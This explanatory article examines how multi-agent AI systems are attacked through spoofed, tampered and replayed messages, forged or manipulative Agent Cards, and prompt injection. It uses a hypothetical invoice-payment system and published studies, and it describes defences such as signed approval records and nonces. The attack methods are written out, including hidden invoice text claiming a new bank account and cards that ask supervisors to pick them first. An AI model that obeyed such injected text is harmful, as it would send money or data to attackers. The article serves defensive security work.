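# Spoofed messages, replayed messages and unexpected delegation in multi-agent AI systems: how compromise is detected and how far it has spread

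## How do AI agents pass work to each other, and where can an attacker interfere?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. For example, an agent with access to a customer's bank account can pay a bill instead of just explaining how, as a chatbot would. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security and defines an agent by four abilities: taking in instructions or outside data, planning over several steps, calling tools, and updating a memory with the outcome.

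In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one job. Typically, a supervisor agent (often called an "orchestrator" in the literature) splits the task and assigns the parts to worker agents, which can pass some of their work on to other agents. Delegation means handing over a task together with some authority to act, and it can happen between agents run by different companies. For example, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a user's agent booking a trip by dealing with the agents of hotels and train companies.

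Agents act on the messages other agents send them, so an attacker who can forge, alter or replay those messages can use the whole system for their own ends. An attacker who takes control of a single agent can do the same by using it to steer the rest.

### One invoice, six agents

A hypothetical company pays its suppliers through six agents. A supervisor assigns every step. The invoice reader pulls the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account from each invoice. The vendor checker compares these with the company's supplier records, and the approver decides whether the company owes the money. The payer can order bank transfers. The reporter writes a daily summary for the finance team. The company's one firm rule is that the payer may act only after the approver.

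An invoice for €4,800 arrives from a paper supplier, and the following happens.

1. **Discovery.** The supervisor needs an agent that can read invoices. In a small system a developer has written the agents' addresses into a configuration file. In a larger one the supervisor searches a directory and reads the description that each agent publishes there.
2. **Assignment.** The supervisor picks the invoice reader and sets what it may do for this task: open one file and nothing else.
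3. **Message.** The supervisor sends the task in ordinary language, with a task number, a link to the file and a credential, meaning a piece of data that shows who is calling.
4. **Tool call.** The invoice reader calls a document tool, gets the text of the invoice back, and its model picks out the three values.
5. **Result.** The invoice reader returns the values to the supervisor, which copies them into the next assignment, for the vendor checker. The same loop then runs with the vendor checker and the supplier database, the approver and the purchase orders, and finally the payer and the bank.
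6. **Shared memory.** Each worker also records its result in a shared ledger. In the evening the reporter reads the ledger and writes its summary.

The payer receives the approval as a line in the supervisor's message, not directly from the approver, so in this simple build the company's one firm rule holds only as long as that line is true. The reporter gets no message from the payer, but a false entry in the ledger still ends up in the evening summary. A log of messages between agents would show no link between the payer and the reporter.

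*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives a similar example. A false entry in an AI assistant's memory affects its checks on a supplier payment, the assistant reports that the payment meets company policy, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. The example is an illustration and names no victim. The attacker doesn't need to forge a message, only to get one bad record into a store that an agent later reads.

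### What A2A and MCP do

Two standards cover most of the steps above. The AI company Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to give agents a common way to connect to tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which standardizes how agents find each other and exchange tasks. Under A2A, each agent advertises itself through a document called an Agent Card. In the invoice system, the payer would reach the bank through MCP, and the supervisor would reach the payer through A2A. Kong and colleagues report that hundreds of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had announced support for MCP by the time of their survey.

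A2A messages travel as ordinary web requests. According to Tyk's *A2A security*, a software vendor's guide for developers, the request's headers carry the sender's identity and credentials, and the body carries the task. Conventional code can check the headers, while the language model works from the body. A valid header therefore shows who opened the connection, but not whether the text in the body is true or where the sender got it.

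For a short task, the worker streams its updates over the connection that is already open. For a long one, it can post the result later to a web address that the requesting agent registered in advance. Tyk lists that address as a separate attack surface because, without authentication, an outsider can post a false result to it. If the supervisor waits overnight for the vendor checker's result and accepts anything posted there, an attacker can supply a false one without compromising the vendor checker.

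### Three attackers

Four kinds of attack matter here. Spoofing makes a message or an agent appear to come from the wrong party. Tampering alters a genuine message before it reaches its recipient. Replay resends a genuine message or credential so that it takes effect again. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) lists repeated actions and agents falling out of sync among the results of replay. Redirected delegation diverts a task, or the authority that goes with it, to an agent or purpose the requester did not intend.

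Which of these an attacker can manage depends mostly on where the attacker stands.

**The channel attacker** can reach the medium that carries the messages but controls none of the agents. The medium may be a network link or an internal message bus, a shared service that all the agents use to send and receive messages. Sotiropoulos describes systems that pass plans and results over such buses without checking who sent a message or whether anybody changed it. In the invoice system, a channel attacker could send the payer a message in the supervisor's name, replace the account number in the vendor checker's result while it is in transit, or resend yesterday's payment order.

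**The false agent** is a program that the attacker registers as if it belonged to the system. In the A2A version that Sotiropoulos describes, the attacker copies a genuine agent's description and registers a fake peer under it. The other agents then start sending the fake their coordination messages, so the attacker doesn't have to intercept anything. A fake vendor checker would receive real invoices from the supervisor and could mark every one as verified. The security company PointGuard AI, which sells a product against false registration, says in *OWASP ASI07* that such registration is easy to reproduce across vendors' systems. Kong and colleagues, who have less of a stake, also report that their test attacks on MCP and A2A took little effort.

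**The compromised agent** is a genuine member of the system that the attacker either controls or misleads. An attacker who controls the agent has its credentials or the machine it runs on. To mislead the agent, the attacker only has to get it to read the right text. Either way, the agent's messages come from the correct address with the correct credential. A compromised invoice reader can report a false account number. A compromised supervisor can tell the payer that the approver has agreed when the approver never saw the invoice.

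| | Spoofing | Tampering | Replay | Redirected delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel attacker | Yes, by writing under another agent's name | Yes, on messages in transit | Yes, with any message the attacker has copied | Only by forging or altering an assignment |
| False agent | Yes, this is how it gets in | Only on data that passes through it | Only with messages and credentials it has received | Yes, by drawing tasks to itself |
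| Compromised agent | Seldom needed, though it can credit a false statement to another agent | Yes, on data that passes through it | Yes, with messages and credentials it holds | Yes, with genuine authority |

Authentication protects well against the attackers in the first two rows of the table, but much less well against the last. Authenticating a message establishes that it came from the holder of a particular credential, and a digital signature also proves that the text hasn't changed since it was signed. The channel attacker has no valid key, so forged and altered messages fail the check. A replayed message passes because it still carries its valid signature, so the recipient needs some other way to recognise repeats. The false agent also fails, provided that the directory requires proof of identity before listing an agent. If the directory lists anyone who registers, the false agent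 gets a valid credential of its own, and authentication then proves only that its messages come from the same agent that registered.

A compromised invoice reader passes all of these checks. Its signature is genuine because the invoice reader really did send the message. But the account number in the message is false, and checking the signature doesn't reveal that.

Operators can defend against a compromised agent by limiting what it may do, checking its claims against an independent record, or monitoring its behaviour. Sotiropoulos recommends message signing and mutual authentication, in which both sides prove who they are, to catch spoofed messages. Separately, he tells operators to monitor agents for unexpected tool use and new communication partners, and to treat anomalies as they would a possible insider threat.

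He also shows how a genuine agent can end up with authority nobody meant to give it. A coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. When it hands over a task, the token leaks to an orchestrating agent with lower privileges. An attacker then sends that agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to make a private code repository public or delete it. The attacker does this without stealing a credential or impersonating an agent. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has real power and uses it for the wrong person.

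### Prompt injection

The usual way to mislead a genuine agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in something the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. Suppose the paper supplier's invoice contains a line in white type on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks, the new account has already been verified, and payment is due today. Nobody at the company sees the line, but the document tool extracts it with the rest of the text. The invoice reader's model then has to determine from the wording alone whether the line is a fact about the invoice, an instruction from the company or an attempt at theft.

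The technique has worked against Microsoft's widely used Copilot assistant. In the EchoLeak exploit, the attacker sent an email with hidden instructions to somebody inside the target organisation. In Sotiropoulos's variant of the case, the user later asks Copilot to summarise the email thread, and Copilot instead gathers earlier messages and attachments and sends them out. The victim doesn't have to click anything. Copilot leaked the data with the victim's permissions, so a check on Copilot's identity would have found nothing wrong.

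Prompt injection also changes what a forged message between agents can do. A conventional payment program accepts a message with fixed fields, such as an amount, an account and a date. A forger can put false values in those fields, but the program will still only make payments. An agent takes instructions in ordinary language, so a forged message to the payer could tell it to split the sum into several small transfers, leave the transfer out of the ledger, or ask the vendor checker for the full list of suppliers and their accounts. The damage is limited only by the payer's tools and permissions, and the attacker doesn't need to know those in advance because they can use the forged message to ask the payer about them.

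Ordinary software has a version of this problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a vulnerable program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, and as Sotiropoulos puts it, "agents interpret text as intent". Developers can label the untrusted parts and train the model to ignore instructions in them. This lowers the attacker's success rate but, unlike the database fix, doesn't guarantee that the model will never follow those instructions.

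The injected text can also spread from one agent to another. Sotiropoulos lists other agents' output, along with PDFs and emails, as places where attackers hide instructions. If the invoice reader copies the hidden line into a "notes" field, the supervisor passes it to the vendor checker and then to the approver, each time in an authenticated message from a legitimate agent. Hossain and colleagues warn that an injection that changes an agent's goals then affects its plans and choice of tools, and that nobody may notice until after many intermediate actions. Their review also found 3.9 papers on attacks for every paper on defences.

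### OWASP's definition

OWASP, an open community known for its ranked lists of software security risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Entry ASI07 is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". According to OWASP's summary of the entry, on a slide presented by Sotiropoulos, who chaired the work, a lack of "encryption, authentication, or semantic validation of exchanges between agents" leads to "message tampering, replay, or goal manipulation". The slide is labelled "Release Candidate", so the published wording may differ a little.

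The three missing controls are encryption, which keeps outsiders from reading messages; authentication, which establishes who sent them; and semantic validation, which checks whether the content makes sense, for example whether an account number matches the one the company has paid for the last three years. Only semantic validation does much against a compromised agent, but it is also the hardest to specify, because somebody has to decide what counts as sensible for each kind of message.

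ASI07 covers only some of the things that can go wrong between agents. OWASP classifies weak limits on delegated authority, including the case of the leaked GitHub token, under ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse), and faults that spread from agent to agent under ASI08 (cascading failures). A few months before the Top 10 appeared, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) argued in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* that OWASP's earlier guidance on multi-agent systems left gaps, including failures that spread from the agent that plans a task to the agents that carry it out.

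It is harder to say how often any of this happens outside a laboratory. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post for the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that spoofed messages between agents "misdirected entire clusters", and they insist that the risks on the list are not theoretical. They attach a named incident or exploit, such as EchoLeak, to six of the ten entries, but not to ASI07, the entry on communication between agents.

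## How can an attacker forge or alter a message between agents?

The payer in the invoice system relies on three things it can't observe: that the supervisor found the company's real vendor checker, that the payment order came from the supervisor, and that the approver agreed. An attacker can publish a false Agent Card so that the supervisor picks the wrong vendor checker, send the payer an order under the supervisor's name, or get "the approver has agreed" into an otherwise genuine message. In most of these cases, the recipient checks something but concludes more than the check shows.

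### A false Agent Card

Under A2A, an agent's operator publishes its Agent Card as a file at a fixed path on a web domain. A supervisor agent looking for another agent to take on a task downloads the file and puts its free text into the language model's context. The model then decides whether to hand over the task, without a person reading the card first.

At this point, the supervisor can easily use the encrypted web connection to check that the file came from the domain in the address, and a parser to check that it has the right fields. The supervisor then assumes that the agent belongs to the company named in the card and can do what the description promises, although the checks don't establish either.

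*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) describes the simplest forgery, in which an attacker publishes a forged agent card at a malicious domain. Suppose the company buys its vendor checks from an outside firm. The attacker registers a domain that differs from the firm's by one letter, copies the firm's card, and changes the address that receives tasks. The domain's web certificate is valid because the attacker controls the domain.

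The attacker can also break into the real firm's web server and replace its card with a false one. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) consider this the more severe case, because the false card inherits any trust the firm had earned, including a place on the company's list of approved suppliers.

A2A partly addresses both attacks by letting a provider sign its card with a private key. The supervisor can then verify the signature with the matching public key. This prevents the card from being swapped undetected, unless the provider kept the private key on the same server as the card. Signing is less effective against the look-alike domain, whose owner can sign the copied card with their own key, so the supervisor has to know in advance which key belongs to the real firm.

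The signature is also optional. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification defines 14 card fields and requires eight: the name, description, version, supported interfaces, capabilities, input formats, output formats and skills. These eight describe the agent but provide no proof that the description is true. Other optional fields include the name of the organisation behind the agent and the ways in which callers must authenticate. Authentication itself is optional too. The specification doesn't fix how agents find each other's cards, and it gives no binding guidance on whether to trust a card beyond checking its format.

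An attacker can sometimes get an agent selected without impersonating anyone, by writing a persuasive agent card. Kong and colleagues set up two flight-booking agents, one honest and one malicious, and sent an A2A client the same request 20 times. When both cards had ordinary descriptions, the client sometimes picked the honest agent and sometimes the malicious one. The researchers then rewrote the malicious card to repeat that its agent had the richest features and to ask the client to select it first. After that, the client always selected it. The test favoured the attacker, because the user had asked for "the most feature-rich agent" and the card echoed the request. Still, the client's only evidence about either agent's features was what the agent's owner had written.

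Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also cite a controlled study by Deshmukh and colleagues in which manipulated cards redirected supervisors to addresses the attacker controlled.

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of six attacks that cover every stage of A2A. It divides the risks into supply-chain manipulations, which involve problems with the components a system takes in, and weaknesses in the protocol's own logic. Two of the attacks, card spoofing and capability cloaking, work through the Agent Card. Capability cloaking, as its name suggests, conceals what an agent can really do. The benchmark tests whether a system withstands these attacks, but doesn't include a tool for screening cards before a supervisor reads them.

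### How well can software screen the cards?

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built such a tool, SECCARD. It first checks that a card has the required fields. It then applies fixed rules to find warning signs such as commands, superlatives, invisible characters, suspicious web addresses and skills that don't fit the agent's description. Finally, a language model labels the card benign, suspicious or malicious. The model has no tools or memory, so a card that misleads it can only cause a wrong verdict.

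They sort card manipulations into ten kinds. To test the judges, they took 60 harmless cards from real websites and made one altered version of each card for every kind. The last column of the table gives the share of altered cards that the worst and best of nine language models caught.

| Manipulation | What the attacker puts in the card | Caught, worst to best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Instructions to the supervisor's model | 52–100% |
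| Ranking manipulation | Boasts and made-up performance figures | 17–100% |
| Evaluator manipulation | Requests for a clean verdict from security checkers | 20–97% |
| Skill deception | Skills that differ from what the agent really does | 13–98% |
| Skill chaining | Skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together | 25–98% |
| Out-of-context skills | Skills that don't fit the agent's purpose, such as a weather agent that trades cryptocurrency | 18–100% |
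| Unicode tricks | Look-alike or unusual characters that disguise instructions | 43–100% |
| Context pollution | Long harmless text around a malicious instruction | 48–97% |
| URL pivot | A misleading address for the agent | 53–100% |
| Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory details | 27–98% |

Detection depends more on which model is the judge than on the kind of attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards, while Mistral Nemo, a small open model, caught 33.7%. On a separate set of 260 malicious or suspicious cards that a language model wrote from scratch, the same two models caught 92.3% and 25.8%.

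The 97% came with a false alarm on one of the 60 unaltered cards, or 1.7%. That false alarm rate is probably too low. When the same judges read all 282 harmless cards in the researchers' collection, GPT-5.5 raised false alarms on 5.0% of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 raised them on 25.9%, compared with 5.0% on the smaller set. All nine judges had lower false alarm rates on the 60 cards, although the researchers say they drew those cards at random from the 282. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Opus's, and the paper offers no other explanation. The higher rates are safer to plan around when using such a checker, because each false alarm either keeps a legitimate agent out of the workflow or sends its card to a person for review.

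The collection came from a search of 36.1 million internet domains, which found only 310 valid cards. Two people labelled them independently, agreed on 300, and settled the rest by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was closer to pushy advertising than to theft. It belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein, and its description included the claim that Einstein "should be the top recommendation".

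So there is little sign of criminals using public Agent Cards, but there were also very few public cards to abuse. The search couldn't reach the private directories where companies list their internal agents. The labellers judged only the text of each card and didn't test the agents, so a faithful copy of an honest firm's card would probably have looked benign to them, just as it would to a language model.

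The test attackers were also less capable than a determined real attacker, because none of them rewrote a card after seeing it fail against the judge. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave attackers who adapt their cards to future work. They also measured whether the checker flagged a card, not whether the card would have fooled a working supervisor. I therefore expect the checker to stop crude manipulation but do worse against an attacker who has a copy of it.

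### A forged sender

An attacker can bypass discovery and send the payer a message with the supervisor's name in the sender field. If the payer checks only that field, it cannot distinguish the forgery from a real message. Many systems also require a bearer token, a string that works for whoever holds it. The payer treats a valid token as evidence that the supervisor sent the message, but an attacker with a stolen copy passes the same check.

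*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* compares how A2A, CORAL and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) handle this. CORAL routes messages between agents through a central server and settles payments on a blockchain. ACP sends tasks as ordinary web requests, and its developers have since announced a merger with A2A. The researchers attacked CORAL's official server, built their own simulation of ACP, and judged A2A from published literature without testing it.

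CORAL's server accepted the researchers' connections in all 50 trials when they used a valid session number but the wrong secret key. It also accepted them in all 50 trials when they used the name of an agent that didn't exist in the session. The server logged the mismatch but left the connection open, so an impostor could read the session's traffic.

The same server rejected every forged or altered message that the researchers posted from outside, because it accepts only messages that carry the identifier of a live connection, and these didn't. The researchers therefore rate CORAL as protected against tampering. That rating is generous, because the server had just given live connections to strangers. An impostor might be able to use the identifier from such a connection to send forged messages. The researchers raise this possibility but didn't test it or try to alter messages in a live stream.

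ACP lets agents sign each part of a message, and the researchers' analysis of the design concludes that these signatures stop tampering. But in their simulation they deliberately checked only some signatures, to imitate a careless operator, and altered messages got through. The simulation doesn't measure how many operators leave the checks partly off.

A2A ranks worst, with weaknesses in 12 of 14 categories. The researchers mainly criticize its messaging because it encrypts the connection but doesn't enforce a signature on each message. Yet they also describe A2A's architecture as using cryptographic signatures to protect message integrity. They never ran an A2A system, so their ranking of the three protocols deserves little weight. Their best-supported finding is that CORAL's server failed, but those failures affect only one implementation, and its developers can fix them.

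### What agents do with an altered message

If an attacker gets onto the channel and can change what one agent receives, the other agents might notice that something is wrong and correct it. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests how often they do.

In the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, the attacker can intercept messages sent to a single victim agent but can't touch the agent itself, the other agents or their tools. A separate language model reads each intercepted message, assesses how far its earlier attempts have moved the victim towards the attacker's goal, and writes a new instruction to fit the conversation. The victim then passes the result on in its own name.

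The researchers ran the attack on systems built with AutoGen and Camel, two multi-agent toolkits, and connected the agents in four ways. In a chain, each of three agents passes its work to the next. In a tree, pairs of lower agents discuss the problem and report to two upper agents, which decide the answer. In a complete network, three agents all talk to each other. In a random network, four agents get new connections for every task.

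The attacker tried to make the system either refuse the task or produce a particular false result. The false result was a changed answer on multiple-choice science questions, or an extra function that scans the user's file names in programming tasks. The table shows how often the attacks on AutoGen succeeded on biology questions and on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

| Connections | Biology: changed answer | Biology: refusal | Programming: extra function | Programming: refusal |
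|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 96.3% | 95.2% | 86.5% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 83.9% |
| Complete | 43.9% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Random | 51.5% | 89.2% | 82.6% | 84.9% |

The chain did worst on the biology questions because downstream agents had no other source to compare the answer with. In the tree and the complete network, other agents could object to the changed answer, and the attack failed more than half the time. The invoice system is close to a chain because the payer acts on what it receives without discussing the invoice with anyone.

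Discussion hardly helped with the programming tasks. The extra function didn't stop the program from solving the problem, so the other agents had little reason to object. In the biology questions, the attack moved each answer four letters along the alphabet, for example from B to F, which isn't an option when the choices are A to D. A changed account number on an invoice is more like the extra function than the changed biology answer, because one account number looks much like another.

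He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain and has no step for monitoring or correction, the attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the victim and the task. In ChatDev, it succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases through the chief technology officer and the programmer, who take part in writing the code, but never through the chief executive or the chief product officer. The researchers attribute the difference to ChatDev's rules, which fix the goal and the expected output of each phase. For example, an agent that may only return a choice of programming language has little room to pass on an attacker's instruction.

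These success rates apply to an attacker who already has access to the channel. The study didn't measure how hard it is to get that access, and encryption would have kept many such attackers out. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In the study, stronger models in the victim system resisted better and stronger models on the attacker's side did more damage, so newer models could raise or lower the rates.

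### "The approver has agreed"

An attacker can use the third opening without a false card or a forged sender. The payer's only evidence of the approval is a line in the supervisor's message. The payer has checked that the supervisor sent the message, but it has not checked anything about the approver, and its model treats the approval as given.

Text hidden in an invoice can end up as the line that reports the approver's decision, and the payer then can't tell whether the approver made that decision or a stranger wrote the line.

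He and colleagues came closest to measuring how much a confident tone helps an attacker. They wrote three increasingly persuasive versions of their attacking agent by giving it more expertise, better evidence and a firmer attitude. On the biology questions in AutoGen's complete network, the success rate for changing the answer rose from 13.6% with the least persuasive version to 30.3% and then 43.9%. In the tree network, it rose from 19.5% to 40.7%. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of claiming a role, but it suggests that the agents gave weight to how a message sounded, which an attacker controls completely.

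Text in a message should never count as approval. The payer's ordinary software, outside the language model, should refuse any transfer that arrives without a separate record it can verify came from the approver. Telling the payer's model to be more suspicious is a weaker defense, because it leaves the decision with the same model that the text is meant to persuade.

### How the approver can prove that it agreed

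Two common techniques could protect the approval on its way to the payer. The simpler one is mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption behind secure websites. It normally requires only the website to prove its identity, but mutual TLS requires both sides to do so.

Each agent holds a private key and a certificate that links the matching public key to the agent's name. A certificate authority, which the company may run itself, signs the certificates. When the approver connects to the payer, each sends its certificate and uses its private key to sign data from the opening exchange. Each then checks that the other's certificate comes from the right authority and that the signature matches the public key in it. A thief who has copied only the certificate can't produce that signature, because the certificate doesn't contain the private key. The agents also agree on new encryption keys for the session.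 If anyone changes a message on the way, the recipient detects the change and drops the connection.

All of this depends on the certificate authority. Kong and colleagues point to a flaw in the email checks of SSL.com, a commercial authority, that let attackers obtain valid certificates for other people's domains.

Mutual TLS also protects only one connection at a time. In the invoice system, the approver reports to the supervisor over one connection, and the supervisor writes to the payer over another. The payer can be sure it is talking to the supervisor, but the supervisor can change the approval before forwarding it. So can any relay that decrypts the traffic.

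A digital signature on the approval itself survives the whole journey. For the €4,800 invoice, it would work as follows.

1. The approver's software writes the decision into a record with fixed fields: the word "approved", the invoice number, the supplier, the amount, the bank account, the payer's name as recipient, the time, and a nonce, which is a value used only once so that the payer can recognise a repeated message.
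2. The software computes a short fingerprint of the record, which changes if anybody alters a single character, and signs it with the approver's private key. A separate signing program should hold that key, where the approver's language model can't read it.
3. The approver gives the record and the signature to the supervisor, which forwards both.
4. The payer's software looks up the approver's public key in a list that the company maintains. It mustn't accept a key that arrives with the message, because a forger would simply enclose their own.
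5. The software computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature. If anybody has changed the record, or signed it with a different key, the check fails.
6. The software compares the signed record with the payment order. The invoice, amount and account must match, the record must name this payer, and the company's rules must allow the approver to approve such a payment.

The payer's language model isn't used in the last three steps, so persuasive text can't affect them. A compromised supervisor can still withhold the approval, but it can't forge one or change the account number.

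The signature protects only what the record contains. If the approver signed just "invoice 1182 approved", a compromised supervisor could attach that genuine approval to an order with the attacker's bank account in it, and the signature would still verify. Designers therefore need to include in the signed record every detail that affects where the money goes.

A company that uses A2A would have to add this itself. The signature field that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe covers the Agent Card but not the messages that follow, and the comparison of the three protocols found no enforced signature on A2A messages. The supervisor can use a signed card to check who published the approver's description, but the payer can't use it to check what the approver decided about this invoice.

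### A valid signature on a false statement

The signed record doesn't help if prompt injection has misled the approver. If the approver's model acts on the hidden line about the supplier's new bank, its software writes a record with the attacker's account number and signs it with the correct key. The payer confirms that the record is unchanged and that the payment order matches it in every field, then pays the attacker.

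The signature proves only that the approver approved the payment. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* makes the same point about ACP, where signed message parts can still carry malicious instructions that the receiving model follows. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues make a similar point about Agent Cards, because a provider can correctly sign a card that contains false claims.

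Fixed fields limit the harm a misled approver can do. It can approve the wrong payment, but it can't use an approval record to give the payer any other instruction, because the record has no field for one. Catching the wrong payment requires information from outside the conversation, such as the company's payment history or a phone call to a number that didn't come from the invoice.

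## What can an attacker gain by repeating a genuine message?

The payer's checks on a signed approval would still pass if an attacker resent the same approval and payment order the next day. The record and the approver's key would not have changed, so the old signature would still verify. The attacker needs only a copy of the message and doesn't have to hold the key or understand what the message says.

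Copies of genuine messages are easy to obtain inside a multi-agent system. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which each agent does part of a task and hands the rest to another agent. Under the paper's protocol, every agent passes on the full series of signed messages so far, which lets the next agent check the history. This also gives each later agent a genuine copy of every earlier message.

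TLS stops an eavesdropper from re-sending recorded traffic, but a supervisor, message queue or log file at the end of the connection holds the decrypted text. An attacker who obtains that text can send it over a new connection. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) warns that channel encryption doesn't prevent replay between agents.

Software can request a nonce and still fail to check it. Project Veraison produces software that verifies signed reports, called quotes, about the state of a computer. Each quote contains a nonce chosen for that session. According to *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), the project's reference code checked the signature and the reported state but never the nonce, so it accepted an identical old quote in a new session. With a patch and a rule that compared the nonces, it rejected the same quote. This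 demonstrates replay of reports about machines, not of messages between agents.

### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

The problem is much older than AI agents. In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) designed a way for two computers to agree on a secret key with the help of a trusted server that already shares a different secret key with each of them. If the supervisor wanted to talk to the payer, the method would work like this.

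1. The supervisor sends the server both agents' names and a nonce.
2. The server creates a new conversation key. It sends this key back to the supervisor with the nonce and a sealed packet that only the payer can open. The packet contains the conversation key and the supervisor's name.
3. The supervisor forwards the packet to the payer.
4. The payer opens the packet, picks a nonce of its own, and sends it encrypted with the conversation key.
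5. The supervisor decrypts the payer's nonce, subtracts one, and sends back the result, again encrypted.

The supervisor can recognise an old reply from the server because it would contain the wrong nonce. The payer hasn't exchanged a nonce with the server, so it can't tell whether the packet is new. Needham and Schroeder saw this and added the last two steps, in which the sender has to prove that it knows the conversation key.

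Denning and Sacco (1981), in *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols*, considered what happens if an attacker learns an old conversation key. *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* describes how the attacker records the packet in step 3, takes as long as necessary to break its key, and sends the packet again. The payer replies with a fresh nonce, and the attacker can answer correctly because they know the key. The payer then treats the connection as a secure one to the supervisor, which isn't taking part. Schroeder, Gifford and Needham, in *Authentication Revisited*, acknowledge that the attacker could keep impersonating the supervisor indefinitely.

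Denning and Sacco's remedy was to add a timestamp to the packet so that the payer can refuse an old one, which also makes the last two steps unnecessary. But an attacker can still resend the packet while its timestamp is acceptable. The protocol catalogue of LSV, a French computer science laboratory, records an attack of this kind that Gavin Lowe described in 1997, in which the recipient opens a second session.

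Needham and Schroeder had already described a defence against this for electronic mail in their 1978 paper. A mail recipient can't send the sender a nonce and wait for a reply, because the sender may be offline. So the recipient keeps a register of the sender and timestamp of every message received. It rejects a message that is already on the register or older than a fixed limit, and it deletes entries only once they have passed that limit. An agent that collects messages from a queue overnight can use the same rule, since its senders may be offline too.

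### Instructions, credentials and old delegations

**Repeating an instruction** makes an agent carry it out again. In the invoice system, the payer would pay the same €4,800 twice. The money would go to the real supplier, so an attacker gains little unless they are working with the supplier. An attacker gains more by repeating a payment order that already contains their own account number, or a request for confidential data if they can read the answer.

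Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested replay on a prototype built with A2A. In their made-up healthcare example, a reimbursement claim passes through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. They re-sent a genuine signed request in 100 runs, and the recipient rejected it every time because it had already seen the nonce. All the runs used the same attack, so they show that the check works consistently, but not that it would stop 100 different attackers. The researchers didn't try the replay on the version of their system without nonces, so the study gives no success rate for an undefended system.

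*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* describes an attacker repeating hotel bookings through A2A, but this is a threat model based on other literature. It also cites a 66% replay success rate from another study without describing the test, so the figure is hard to use. Laws and colleagues define 13 attacks by malicious agents, but none is a replay. They instead prove that their protocol prevents replay.

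**Repeating a credential** gives an attacker more freedom than repeating a message, because a stolen bearer token lets the attacker write new requests and do anything the token permits until it expires. Such thefts have happened outside multi-agent systems. *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) mentions numerous published cases, including a prominent one at GitHub, in which attackers stole tokens issued under OAuth, the standard that many web services use to grant access.

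For agents, the evidence in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* is again a threat model. It finds that A2A doesn't enforce an expiry time on tokens, that CORAL's tokens last 24 hours by default, and that ACP recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them. Long-lived tokens are convenient when an agent may pause for hours mid-task, but they also give a thief more time to use a stolen one.

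**Repeating an old delegation** can restore authority that somebody has withdrawn. Suppose the finance manager signs a permission on Monday that lets the supervisor order payments of up to €10,000, then cancels it on Wednesday. On Friday the supervisor, now compromised, shows the payer the signed permission. If the payer hasn't received the cancellation, it will accept the permission.

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* includes this risk in its threat model for A2A, where agents may store old tokens locally and receive no central signal to stop accepting them. Donno and colleagues tested a similar attack by attaching used authorisation evidence to a request. Their prototype rejected the evidence in all 100 runs, and it also rejected expired evidence. They left revocation out of the study, so they didn't test permission that had been withdrawn before it was used or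 had expired.

A nonce wouldn't help in that last case, because if the supervisor never used Monday's permission, the payer has never seen its nonce. Either the payer has to check with the issuer whether the permission has been cancelled, or the issuer has to make permissions that expire soon after anyone would want to cancel them.

### How the payer can recognise a repeated message

A nonce lets the payer recognise an exact repeat for as long as it stores the value. A timestamp limits how long the payer must store it, because the payer can refuse any message older than a few minutes. A timestamp alone still allows what *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes as "sub-window" replays, in which an attacker repeats a warning from one car to another before its timestamp expires.

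A sequence number needs less memory. If the supervisor numbers its messages, the payer can store the last number and refuse anything that isn't higher. But if messages arrive out of order, the payer will refuse a genuine message that was delayed. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025), a proposed standard for agents that hire each other, therefore combines nonces, timestamps and sequence numbers with a sliding window, where the recipient keeps track of recent messages and not just the latest one.

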